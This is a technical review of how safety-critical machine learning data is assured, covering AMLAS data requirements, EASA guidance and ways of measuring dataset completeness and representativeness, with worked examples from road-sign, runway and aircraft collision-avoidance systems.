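| Property | Data requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: Images are "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera | The data come from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
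| Relevance | DR2: All signs are "road signs found on UK roads" | The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that don't apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | DR3: Each box contains "the entirety of the stop sign", even if part of it is hidden | The team trained its labellers and checked a random sample of their boxes |
| Balance | DR4: There is "an equal number of samples for each road sign" in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and reduced the number of speed-limit signs |
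| Completeness | DR5: Samples represent "each viable combination of features" | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

A sceptical reviewer would question several of these rows. The evidence for DR5 covers heavy rain alone, but the requirement is about combinations, such as heavy rain in the dark. For DR4, the team made the classes equal partly by redefining them. This is harmless if the car only has to recognise stop signs, but a car that treats different wildlife warnings differently would need the original classes. Removing the German signs also leaves German roads and buildings in the background of the images.

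These are weaknesses of a short illustration, and a full safety case would presumably deal with them. They also show an advantage of the format, which puts each requirement next to its evidence so that a reader can notice when the two don't match.

### The step that rests on judgement

The team can check much of G3.3 by counting and measuring. Counting images cannot show that the requirements themselves are good enough, so for G3.2 someone has to judge whether data meeting DR1 to DR5 would allow a safe model. Hawkins and colleagues say that justifying this may involve expert review and statistical analysis, but they do not specify how many experts or which analysis.

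This judgement also matters in another example from their guidance, a model that predicts life expectancy for patients with liver failure. The model relies partly on the level of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver works badly. To be complete, the data should "as a minimum" include patients with levels across the range from 5.13 to 32.49. Hawkins and colleagues derive such ranges from normal values, but patients with liver failure often have levels far above normal, so a dataset could meet the requirement without containing any of the sickest patients. Counting would not reveal the problem, because the data would cover the whole stated range, but a liver specialist who read the requirement would probably see it at once.

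In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to justify the desired properties of data "from a safety perspective" as an open question. A developer who follows AMLAS therefore knows where to put the justification for G3.2 but has little guidance on what would make it convincing.

### How AMLAS differs from EASA's approach

EASA requires applicants to satisfy a list of objectives, while AMLAS requires developers to persuade a reviewer with an argument. Because EASA's list is the same for everyone, it is harder to leave out a whole topic. An argument makes it easier to see why a piece of evidence matters, and AMLAS explicitly requires developers to state the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties behind the data requirements. But a well-written argument can persuade a reviewer even if it omits something important.

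In practice, EASA's approach and AMLAS differ less than they seem to. EASA doesn't set thresholds for its data objectives, so an applicant has to argue that 30 images per combination are enough, much as it would under G3.2. AMLAS also has mandatory steps, marked with the word "shall", but a developer has to follow them only if a customer or regulator requires it.

The two approaches differ more in what they require of the data. EASA's representativeness concerns proportions, whereas AMLAS uses "representative" under relevance, to mean that the images look like those the car will take. None of AMLAS's four properties requires realistic proportions, and balancing a dataset often makes its proportions less realistic. For example, a car passes far more speed-limit signs than wild-animal warnings, so a dataset with equal numbers of both is balanced but not representative in EASA's sense.

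Balance is useful because a network that sees very few examples of a class may learn to ignore it, and a test with few examples gives little evidence of how well the network recognises the class. But a balanced test misstates the error rate in service, as dataset A did in the runway example, so the team has to correct the result. Suppose half of the verification images show fog, and the network misses 4% of signs in fog and 0.5% in clear weather. Its error rate in the test is 2.25%. If only 2% of the signs the car passes are in fog, the rate on the road would be about 0.57%. The team can make this correction only if it knows how common fog is, and developers rarely do, as EASA notes.

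EASA wants test data to be complete and representative, whereas Paterson and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on hard cases. A company that needs to satisfy both could keep two test datasets, one with realistic proportions to estimate the error rate and one full of hard cases to look for faults.

### What other frameworks ask of data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, has a working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) that writes objectives for their assurance. In the version known as SCSC-153B, SASWG (2022) has four objectives for data:

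- COM1-1: Developers acquire and control the data appropriately. For instance, they protect the data from unauthorised changes and check that nobody has planted malicious samples in a dataset from outside.
- COM1-2: Processing the data before training doesn't introduce errors.
- COM1-3: The data capture the behaviour that the algorithm should have.
- COM1-4: There is protection against distribution shift, which means that inputs in operation differ from those used in development.

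A separate objective, COM2-5, is to verify the algorithm "with an appropriate level of coverage". Coverage applies to both the inputs and the algorithm's internals, such as the neurons of a network. One suggestion is to test a pedestrian detector on images known to contain no pedestrians, which are easy to produce and can expose errors.

None of the five objectives contains the word "completeness" or "representativeness". SASWG deliberately uses words like "appropriate" so that the objectives suit many industries, and it expects developers to explain how they interpret these words. It compares its objectives with AMLAS stage by stage and describes its own approach as more flexible, because it lists the evidence an argument needs without dictating its form. It also admits that the objectives have more support from theory than from practice. SASWG has since published *Safety Assurance Objectives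 for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

In the AMLAS example, the developers of the stop-sign detector remove foreign signs as irrelevant under DR2. SASWG, however, suggests that a network for British traffic signs could benefit from training on signs from continental Europe and the rest of the world, because this might make it more robust. Both positions can be right if DR2 applies only to the images that test the network. Training images are useful if they improve the network, even if the car will never see anything like them, but test images have to show how well the network does on British roads.

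ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification on AI safety from December 2024, treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported this specification. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including training data. Like AMLAS, it leaves the developer to argue that the data are good enough.

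### Applications and criticism

Paterson and colleagues report that several teams have used AMLAS. Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. They found the first two stages hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment would look like. Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and also found that the context and the safety requirements mattered a great deal. A team led by Hawkins applied all six stages to a wildfire alert system. Their argument addressed two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

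Experience with another system, which helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, is more worrying for anyone who relies on Stage 3. During deployment, the team found hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly finds cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to its hazard analysis, where AMLAS begins. Data requirements derived from the original analysis would not necessarily have covered the new hazard, even if the team had followed them carefully.

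These applications show that people can use the method in quite different fields, but showing that it makes systems safer would require a comparison with similar systems developed without it. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" and say they are evaluating AMLAS further. They welcome outside assessments such as the one by Borg and colleagues. They also say developers should combine AMLAS with standards for the whole system, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

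More specifically, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) criticise AMLAS in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* for giving only high-level guidance and not prescribing how to specify safety requirements in practice. Three of them also wrote AMLAS, and they offer the case study as a complement to the method.

The case study covers a network that detects lane markings for a car on an American motorway. It derives the network's requirements from the requirement that the car must stay within its safe area, with a failure probability of less than 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. For example, the network must find more than 91% of the markings, and more than 99.5% of its detections must be real. These requirements are far more precise than those in the stop-sign example, but setting them also took judgement. When Shahbeigi and colleagues allowed for failures that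 persist from one frame to the next, they calculated that the network would need an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, taking into account validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system.

Shahbeigi and colleagues assume, when deriving these figures, that a dataset collected under rigorous requirements already exists. They consider perfect balance impractical for real perception tasks and leave the effect of the remaining flaws to later work. They also warn that a gap in the dataset can cause a systematic failure, which occurs whenever the car meets a particular kind of input. A low average error rate does not protect against such a failure, so developers have to find the gap and remove the fault before the car goes on the road.

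## How is completeness measured?

EASA's anticipated means of compliance for completeness, MOC DM-07-1, suggests several ways to look for gaps in a dataset, and researchers have proposed others. Most of these methods produce a percentage, which is convenient for a safety argument, but experiments have had mixed results on whether a higher percentage means a more reliable model.

### Counting cells

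EASA describes one method in which the developer divides the range of each ODD parameter into intervals. This splits the ODD into cells, or hypercubes, with one dimension per parameter, and the developer counts the data points in each cell. For the runway detector, one cell might contain all images taken 1 to 1.5 nautical miles out, on the centreline, at an angle of 3°, in 8 to 10 kilometres of visibility, with a high sun and fresh markings on asphalt. The runway table has 15,625 such cells.

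The developer can report the percentage of cells that contain at least one image, or at least 30, and can also list the empty cells. The list is probably more useful than the percentage because the team can use it to plan the next flights.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of parameters and levels. Ten parameters with five levels each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 cells. Keeping the six parameters but dividing each into ten levels gives a million. A dataset of 100,000 images could fill every cell of the original table, but at most 10% of the million-cell table and about 1% of the ten-parameter table.

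Even these figures are optimistic, because some cells will receive several images before others receive any. If all 15,625 cells were equally likely, a team collecting images at random would need about 160,000 on average to get at least one in every cell. Real approaches are far from evenly spread across the cells, so filling the rarest ones would take many more images.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, show what this looks like with real numbers. They work at the German Aerospace Center and applied cell counting to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. It has five inputs:

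| Input | Range | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine options | 9 |

This makes 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced the intruder's vertical rate to a single value because the intruder always flew level in their simulations. They did the same with the previous advisory, which left 192,000 cells.

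Stefani and colleagues then used physics to remove more cells. Suppose that the closest approach is ten seconds away. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 533 feet in that time. If the intruder is more than 633 feet above or below, the gap cannot shrink to the 100 feet that counts as a near collision, so the cell needs no testing. They also removed the cells in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

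Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). After the reduction, the data filled 2,001 of 76,416 cells (2.62%), so the method had discarded more than two-thirds of the filled cells as irrelevant. They expected a low result, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage.

Coverage looks very different when each parameter is measured separately. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, using what appear to be the same simulations but with different ranges. They found data in 89.65% of the altitude levels, 64.35% of the levels of the aircraft's own vertical rate, and all the time levels. A developer who checks each parameter separately can therefore report high coverage of an ODD that is almost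 empty.

Stefani and colleagues say their reductions keep every combination that matters for safety, but this is doubtful in two cases. First, a cell can count as covered after a test with only one of the nine possible previous advisories, although the system uses the previous advisory as an input and may give different advice in the same geometry because of it. Second, if an aircraft is safely descending away from an intruder above it, a faulty network could tell the pilot to climb, and this failure would occur in a cell that the method had removed as harmless.

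The method also needs only one data point per cell. Stefani and colleagues note that a covered cell shows only that someone has tested the region, and that the model may still behave wrongly there. They also admit that treating all cells equally can direct effort towards improbable conditions. Their method still goes further than the 2023 ForMuLA report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, which, by their account, checked completeness for only two categorical parameters and judged the result by eye.

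### Counting combinations of a few parameters

Combinatorial testing avoids the explosion of cells by asking for less. The tester chooses a number *t* and requires every combination of values of any *t* parameters, instead of every combination of all of them. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t*-way coverage of a dataset D as

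CC^t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|

where D^t is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in the data and U^t is the set of all valid ones. Pairwise coverage, which EASA mentions in LM-16 and IMP-12, is complete when this fraction is 1 for *t* = 2.

The runway table has 375 pairs of values. Each image contains 15 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so a team needs at least 25 images to cover them all. Exactly 25 are enough if the team numbers the levels of each parameter from 0 to 4 and chooses one image for each combination of *a*, the level of the distance, and *b*, the level of the lateral offset. For each image, the team sets the vertical angle to *a* + *b*, the visibility to *a* + 2*b*, the sun position to *a* + 3*b* and the runway type to *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after dividing each sum by 5.

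With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the image shows an unmarked runway from 1 to 1.5 nautical miles away, on the centreline, at 3.5°, in 6 to 8 kilometres of visibility, with the sun low on the right. Across the 25 images, every pair occurs exactly once. Larger combinations mostly do not occur at all:

| Parameters combined | Possible combinations | Covered by the 25 images | Images needed to cover all |
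|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 375 | 100% | 25 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 20% | 125 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 4% | 625 |
| 5 | 18,750 | 0.8% | 3,125 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.16% | 15,625 |

The same 25 images have perfect pairwise coverage but almost no cell coverage. If the detector fails only when three particular values occur together, there is an 80% chance that none of the images contains that triple. But pairwise coverage still requires few images as the ODD grows. For ten parameters, a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 1,125 pairs, while full cell coverage would require nearly ten million images.

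A software tester can enter any values, but a team working on a camera system cannot control the weather. It has to create the images in a simulator or count the pairs of values that occur in its recordings.

Stefani and colleagues describe two similar attempts to reduce the number of tests. The CACTus framework, by Diemert and colleagues, combines combinatorial testing with expert judgement to derive a manageable set of scenarios from an ODD. A method for automated driving, by Weissensteiner and colleagues, clusters similar scenarios so that developers can test fewer of them. Stefani and colleagues think the clustering method doesn't account for interactions between parameters, which combinatorial testing is designed to cover.

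The argument for measuring only pairs, or perhaps triples, comes from conventional software. Cody and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo as evidence that a limited number of interactions between components cause nearly all software failures. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) also attributes most failures to interactions between only a few parameters.

This makes sense for software. A programmer might write a rule for when the flaps are extended and the speed is above 200 knots. If the rule is wrong, the mistake affects every flight with those two conditions, regardless of the weather or time of day. Any test that includes both conditions will run the faulty code.

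A neural network has no such rule. The runway detector's output depends on thousands of pixels at once, and each ODD parameter affects many of them. Slight haze, slightly worn markings and a slightly low sun could together cause a failure, even if none of them would alone or in pairs. The detector can also succeed on one image and fail on another with the same pair of conditions because of a cloud. Cody and colleagues acknowledge that faults in machine learning are not always reproducible, and that testing a combination once may therefore be inadequate.

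Many failures of networks may still involve only one or two factors, as when glare alone hides a runway. To find out how many do, researchers would have to repeat the software studies for networks, collecting failures and counting how many factors it takes to cause each one. Cody and colleagues do not do this in their experiments. Without such a count, pairwise coverage is a sensible minimum for the runway detector, but reaching it is a weak reason to stop collecting data.

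### Measuring shapes and densities

Because cell borders are arbitrary, two nearly identical images can fall in different cells, and two quite different images can fall in the same one. Geometric measures instead treat each image as a point in a space whose axes are the ODD parameters, and calculate how much of the space the points occupy.

One measure of completeness is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues found two weaknesses in it in 2024: new samples inside the hull do not increase the coverage, and the method scales poorly to many dimensions.

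The first weakness is serious because coverage can reach 100% even when the dataset contains no ordinary approach. With only the distance, lateral offset and vertical angle from the runway table, eight images, one for each combination of the extreme values, produce a hull that fills the entire box.

A convex hull also includes gaps that should stay outside it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) compares it with several statistical methods on artificial regions of known shape, including a ring, a banana and two separate blobs. The hull includes the hole in the ring and the space between the blobs. Real ODDs can have such gaps. For example, a company might design a detector for daylight and for full darkness with runway lights, but not for twilight.

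Hirschle and colleagues also looked at a measure that places a ball, or hypersphere, around every sample. The result depends heavily on the radius. Very small balls cover almost none of the ODD, even with a large dataset, while large ones can give a coverage above 100%, presumably because they overlap or extend beyond the ODD's edge.

Choosing the radius automatically can exaggerate coverage. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables, draws a ball around each artificial training dataset, extending to the fifth-nearest other training dataset. A benchmark dataset counts as covered if it falls inside a ball. The balls are small in crowded regions, but an isolated training dataset gets a large ball, which can cover benchmarks far from it. In the runway example, a single image far from all the others could cover a large region where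 the team has no other data. The paper therefore also reports a density, based on how many balls contain each benchmark on average.

Hirschle and colleagues proposed two measures. One uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on each sample and adds up the hills. Where the total is low, the data are sparse. According to Stefani and colleagues, this measure showed promise for larger problems and could locate regions with low coverage. A density estimate is also more informative than a hull because it distinguishes a region containing one image from a region containing a thousand.

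The developer still has to decide how wide the hills are and what density is high enough. Hills that are too wide hide real gaps, and hills that are too narrow create false ones. The result of cell counting also depends on the developer's choices, as the AMLAS road-sign example showed. Using two levels per runway parameter instead of five leaves only 64 cells to fill. EASA's warning against justifying a result after the fact applies to these settings too.

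### Images that no table can describe

All these measures need a list of parameters, and a camera image contains far more than a list can describe. Two images in the same cell of the runway table can have different backgrounds, such as a forest and a harbour. EASA concedes in its guidance on representativeness that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". This also applies to completeness, because nobody can count the empty cells for backgrounds without first listing the possible backgrounds.

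Using the pixels as parameters doesn't help, because even a small image can take far too many forms, nearly all of them meaningless noise.

In MOC DM-07-1, EASA suggests principal component analysis (PCA) as one way to assess completeness. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, so that a developer can plot each image as a point in two or three dimensions. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. The developer should add examples where the plot is empty, and either thin out dense clusters or add data elsewhere.

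The plot helps to reveal surprises, such as a group of images from one airport that look unlike all the rest, but it has three weaknesses as a test of completeness. It leaves out most of the dimensions, so points that lie far apart in the full space can look like neighbours. An empty area may represent conditions that cannot occur. And because PCA derives its axes from the data, a condition absent from every image contributes no variation and leaves no visible gap.

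The expectation of an even plot also conflicts with representativeness, since real approaches are not evenly spread.

For data with few dimensions, EASA also mentions a graph-based analysis. The developer arranges the combinations of features in a tree and checks how many of them account for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. For example, the developer might find that half of the runway images come from only 40 of the 15,625 combinations.

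Developers can also run each image through a trained network and use the numbers inside the network as coordinates. Images that the network processes in similar ways then tend to lie close together, and the team can count cells or measure distances in this learned space. But Stefani and colleagues warn that inputs with different meanings can be close together in the space, and similar inputs far apart. The coordinates also have no names, so a gap in the learned space may not correspond to anything a person can describe, whereas a gap in the runway table might mean "no images in haze with a low sun", which a flight crew can act on. Stefani and colleagues consider coverage of the parameters and coverage of the learned space complementary.

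### What the MLEAP project tried

EASA wanted evidence on which of these methods work in practice. MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU, according to the MLEAP Consortium's *EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024). The members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that makes tools for checking AI systems. The consortium worked on three aviation applications:

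| Application | Data | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | 150 hours of Airbus recordings with French and Chinese accents, as well as public recordings | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Photographs taken indoors and outdoors | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Input points from existing lookup tables, split between 45 models | Reproduce the tables |

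The applications differ greatly in how well a developer can define completeness. The ACAS Xu lookup tables contain a finite list of inputs, so the developer can check whether any are missing, but no such list exists for accents or dents.

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's final report, describes how the team chose and tested methods. The team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as requirements that shape the ODD and the other data quality requirements. It then selected the methods that seemed applicable and tried them first on small, simple datasets to check that the tools worked, then on larger ones that the experimenters knew well, and finally on the aviation data. The practice datasets included 60,000 images of clothing, 111,190 images of plants and 1,000 images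 for crater detection.

The methods gave some useful information about tables and images. For speech, the team tried comparing recordings through their embeddings (the coordinates that a network assigns to them), but this did not help. The team dismissed few methods outright, but found none that was enough by itself.

Most of the tools were built for other purposes, so they rarely measured completeness directly. Ideally, a method would isolate each influencing factor, so that a developer could see whether a poor result came from, say, the ODD or the labels. None of the tested methods could do this, even for some of the factors. The consortium concluded that all methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous analysis by experts.

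This is a weaker result than EASA had hoped for. In Issue 02, EASA expected the final report to provide additional means of compliance, with criteria for when to use them. The consortium provides a selection of methods and a general approach, but says its work is not prescriptive.

The consortium also recommends using the trained model's errors to find where the data collected according to the ODD are inadequate. For the runway detector, a cluster of errors on worn concrete would be a reason to collect more images of it, even if every cell for worn concrete already had its 30 images. This seems sensible, since the purpose of complete data is a model that works, but it only reveals weaknesses in conditions the team has tested.

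### Does higher coverage mean better performance?

Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker proposed a measure in 2021 that compares two datasets with each other, instead of comparing one dataset with all possible combinations. Cody and colleagues define this set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) as

SDCC^t(D_T, D_S) = |D_T^t \ D_S^t| / |D_T^t|

This is the share of the *t*-way combinations in dataset D_T that do not occur in dataset D_S. If D_T contains images from operation and D_S contains the training images, a value of 0 means the training data include every combination in the operational images, and a value of 1 means they include none.

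Cody and colleagues tested the measure with MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belongs to a group of digits with closed loops, its average brightness, and its region on a map with 25 squares. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. Each image therefore has six pairs of values. These were the results:

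| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the upright images that the rotated ones lack | Pairs in the rotated images that the upright ones lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues conclude that SDCC correlates with errors, and the third column does rise steadily as accuracy falls. But a developer would mainly want to know the share of new combinations that the network never saw in training, which is in the last column. That share is 7% both at 15°, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75°, where it is usually wrong. The third column may rise only because strongly rotated digits occupy fewer squares of the map. There are also only seven rotations, and anything that increases with the angle would show a similar correlation.

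The choice of factors also mattered a great deal. Cody and colleagues found no correlation in initial experiments without the map, because the loop and brightness factors hardly change when a digit rotates.

A second comparison in the same paper is more convincing because it keeps the rotation constant. Cody and colleagues separated the images with at least one new pair from those with only familiar pairs. The network was less accurate on the images with new pairs. At 15°, it got 81% of them right, compared with 96% of the others. At 45°, the figures were 18% and 49%.

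However, the network often failed even on images with no new pairs. At a rotation of 90°, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only familiar pairs, and the network got 79% of those wrong. The training data covered these images completely by the pairwise measure, but it lacked rotation, which none of the factors described directly.

There is also evidence that better coverage in training improves performance. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports that Lanus and colleagues found that performance was better with datasets of greater coverage. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained only on digits rotated by 15° with one trained on rotations of 0°, 15° and 30°. Both reached 99% accuracy at 15°. On 30,000 images rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°, overall accuracy works out at about 73% for the first network and 85% for the second. The number of images with new pairs was 1,337 for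 the first network and 232 for the second.

This improvement is hard to attribute to coverage alone. The second network had a third more training images, and they included the 30° rotation that made up a third of the test. Coverage and performance both improved because the training data were more varied. A fairer comparison would use datasets of the same size, with the same rotations, that differ only in the combinations they contain.

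Filling empty cells one by one may not improve a model, and may even make it worse. Cody and colleagues continued training the upright-digit network on rotated images. When they used only images with new pairs, its performance did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample made the result worse than the random sample alone. Sampling more broadly, from whole regions of the map in which new pairs occurred, did help. If this also holds for runways, adding a few isolated images in haze with a low sun could raise the coverage figure and harm the detector. The team would do better to collect many varied images from hazy mornings.

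Cody and colleagues present their findings as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that coverage did not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Li and colleagues, however, measured coverage of the neurons inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured coverage of four factors that describe the data. Cody and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to looking at the network's input layer, but one of the factors is the correct digit, which is the network's intended output. Including it also limits the use of their measure in operation, where nobody knows the correct digit in advance.

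In a later study with more varied data, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) found that how well such measures anticipate errors depends on the dataset. To reduce this dependence, they used metric learning, which trains a network to place examples of different classes further apart. Across six public datasets, this increased the difference in coverage between correctly and incorrectly classified data. The improvement is encouraging, but it relies on measuring coverage in a learned space, where the developer may not know what a gap in coverage represents.

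For aviation, a more direct experiment would compare a model's error rates in full, sparse and empty cells of the same ODD. Neither of the 2026 papers by Stefani and colleagues does this, although both analyse simulations of a working system. In the paper on cell counting, Stefani and colleagues suggest a related step for future work, which is to insert faults deliberately and check whether the tests in each cell reveal them.

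## How is representativeness tested?

A dataset can have images in every cell of the ODD and still contain far too many or far too few hazy approaches. To test representativeness, a developer first has to decide what the right proportions are (the target distribution), because statistical tools can't determine them. Many such tools can then measure how far the data depart from the target.

### What EASA asks for

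In MOC DM-07-2, the relevant means of compliance in Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants to verify that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space".

The word "uniformly" and the words in brackets seem to contradict each other. In statistics, sampling a range uniformly usually means that every value is equally likely. A team that did this for the runway detector would collect as many images in poor visibility as in good visibility, whereas a team that followed the words in brackets would collect them in the proportions that aircraft actually meet. "Uniformly" is also unclear in itself, because the visibility bands in the runway table have different widths, so equal numbers of images per band would not be equal numbers per kilometre of visibility.

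The phrase makes more sense if "uniformly" refers to approaches instead of conditions. If every real approach has the same chance of entering the dataset, the conditions will appear in their natural proportions, which fits EASA's definition of representativeness. But a team whose dataset is spread evenly across conditions could still cite the word "uniformly" to justify it.

The usual statistical tests assume that samples are independent. The weather is nearly the same in all frames of one approach, so for a parameter such as visibility the team should count approaches instead of frames.

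For operating parameters such as altitude or time of day, and for simple features such as the brightness of an image, EASA names three tests that may apply:

- The Z-test can compare the average of the data with the average of the target. It misses differences in shape. If half of the images come from 6 a.m. and half from 6 p.m., the average time is noon, although none of the images shows midday light.
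- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between cumulative shares. If 30% of real approaches take place before 9 a.m. but 42% of the images come from those hours, the gap is at least 0.12.
- The chi-squared test divides the range into bins and compares the number of data points in each bin with the number that the target predicts.

### Where the target distribution comes from

All three tests need a target, and EASA does not say where to get one. Stefani and colleagues propose an order of preference in their August 2026 study of collision avoidance, the one that measured each parameter separately. The developer should use data from real operations if they exist, and otherwise data from a representative simulation. If neither is available, a physical argument may justify a simple distribution, such as a uniform or normal one. Expert knowledge and existing standards come next.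 If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. In every case, the developer records the source and the reasons for choosing it.

Real data are the best source but can still mislead. Suppose the runway team takes its target for visibility from five years of airport weather records. The records cover every hour, but airlines fly few approaches at 3 a.m., when fog may be more common. They also include days when the weather kept aircraft on the ground. The team would do better to look up the visibility at the time of each landing. Even then, the records describe past airports and schedules, and the system may fly elsewhere.

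A simulation reproduces the assumptions of the people who built it. A physical argument can be strong for one parameter and useless for another. For example, geometry may determine how long an aircraft spends at each distance from the runway, but it can't be used to estimate how often markings are worn. Experts may be good at naming the conditions that occur but much worse at estimating whether one of them occurs in 1% of flights or in 0.1%.

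No goodness-of-fit test can detect a wrong target, because the test only compares the data with that target. A wrong target also makes the estimated error rate wrong. In the earlier road-sign example, the overall miss rate was 0.57% with 2% of the signs in fog. If the true share of signs in fog is 10%, the miss rate is 0.85%, but test data that match the 2% target perfectly would still give 0.57%.

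### Three formulas

Suppose that the target assigns the share p_i to bin i, and that a dataset of n points has O_i points in that bin, a share of q_i. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = Σ (O_i − n·p_i)² / (n·p_i)

If the data come from the target distribution, χ² is usually close to the number of bins minus one. The developer chooses a significance level, such as 5%, and rejects the data if the probability of getting a χ² at least as high by chance is below that level. For two bins, the limit at 5% is 3.84. A common rule is that the test needs enough data for the expected number of points under the target distribution to be at least five in every bin.

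For example, a parameter might have two bins that should each hold 50% of the data. One bin holds 51% in three of the following datasets and 59% in the smallest.

| Data points | Share in the first bin | χ² | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 3.24 | not rejected |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.4 | not rejected |
| 10,000 | 51% | 4.0 | rejected |
| 1,970,000 | 51% | 788 | rejected |

With a share of 51%, the test rejects any dataset of about 9,600 points or more. The rejection is correct, because 51% in such a large sample is strong evidence that the true share is not exactly 50%. But no real dataset matches its target exactly, and a developer wants to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. The test also rewards having less data. The dataset with 59% passes because it is small, so a team whose data fail could pass by throwing most of them away.

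Cramér's V removes the effect of the sample size. For a comparison between one dataset and one target, Stefani and colleagues give it as

V = √(χ² / n)

V is 0.02 in all three rows with 51% and 0.18 in the row with 59%, so it ranks the datasets sensibly. But V is only a rough estimate for a small dataset, so the number of independent data points still matters.

The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, comes from information theory:

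D(P‖Q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero if the data match the target exactly, and it rises steeply when the data contain very little of something that is common in the target. With a share of 51%, it is 0.0002. If a bin is empty, q_i is zero and the divergence becomes infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with one in a million. If one bin should hold 1% of the data but is empty, and the rest fit perfectly, the divergence is then about 0.08. It would be 0.15 if the zero were replaced with one in a billion instead.

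EASA sets no thresholds for these measures, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They stress that these thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The thresholds for V come from Jacob Cohen, who suggested sizes for small, medium and large effects in a statistics book for the behavioural sciences, and they have no connection to aircraft safety. Half of V is an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is the share of the data that would have to move to other bins to match the target. A dataset with a V of 0.2 could have up to 10% of its points in the wrong bins. In the worst case, where the network always fails in some bins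 and never in others, the measured error rate could be wrong by ten percentage points. A developer who needs an error rate below 1% would have to set a much stricter threshold or show that the network performs about equally well in every bin.

### Two attempts on aviation data

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried goodness-of-fit tests in the 2023 ForMuLA project. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project examined a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so the network does not control anything in flight.

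Stefani and colleagues describe how the ForMuLA team compared the recorded time the aircraft spent in each flight regime with the normal distribution given in the ODD. The team relied mainly on the chi-squared test, but also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and two related tests, Lilliefors and Anderson–Darling. The data passed or failed at a fixed significance level.

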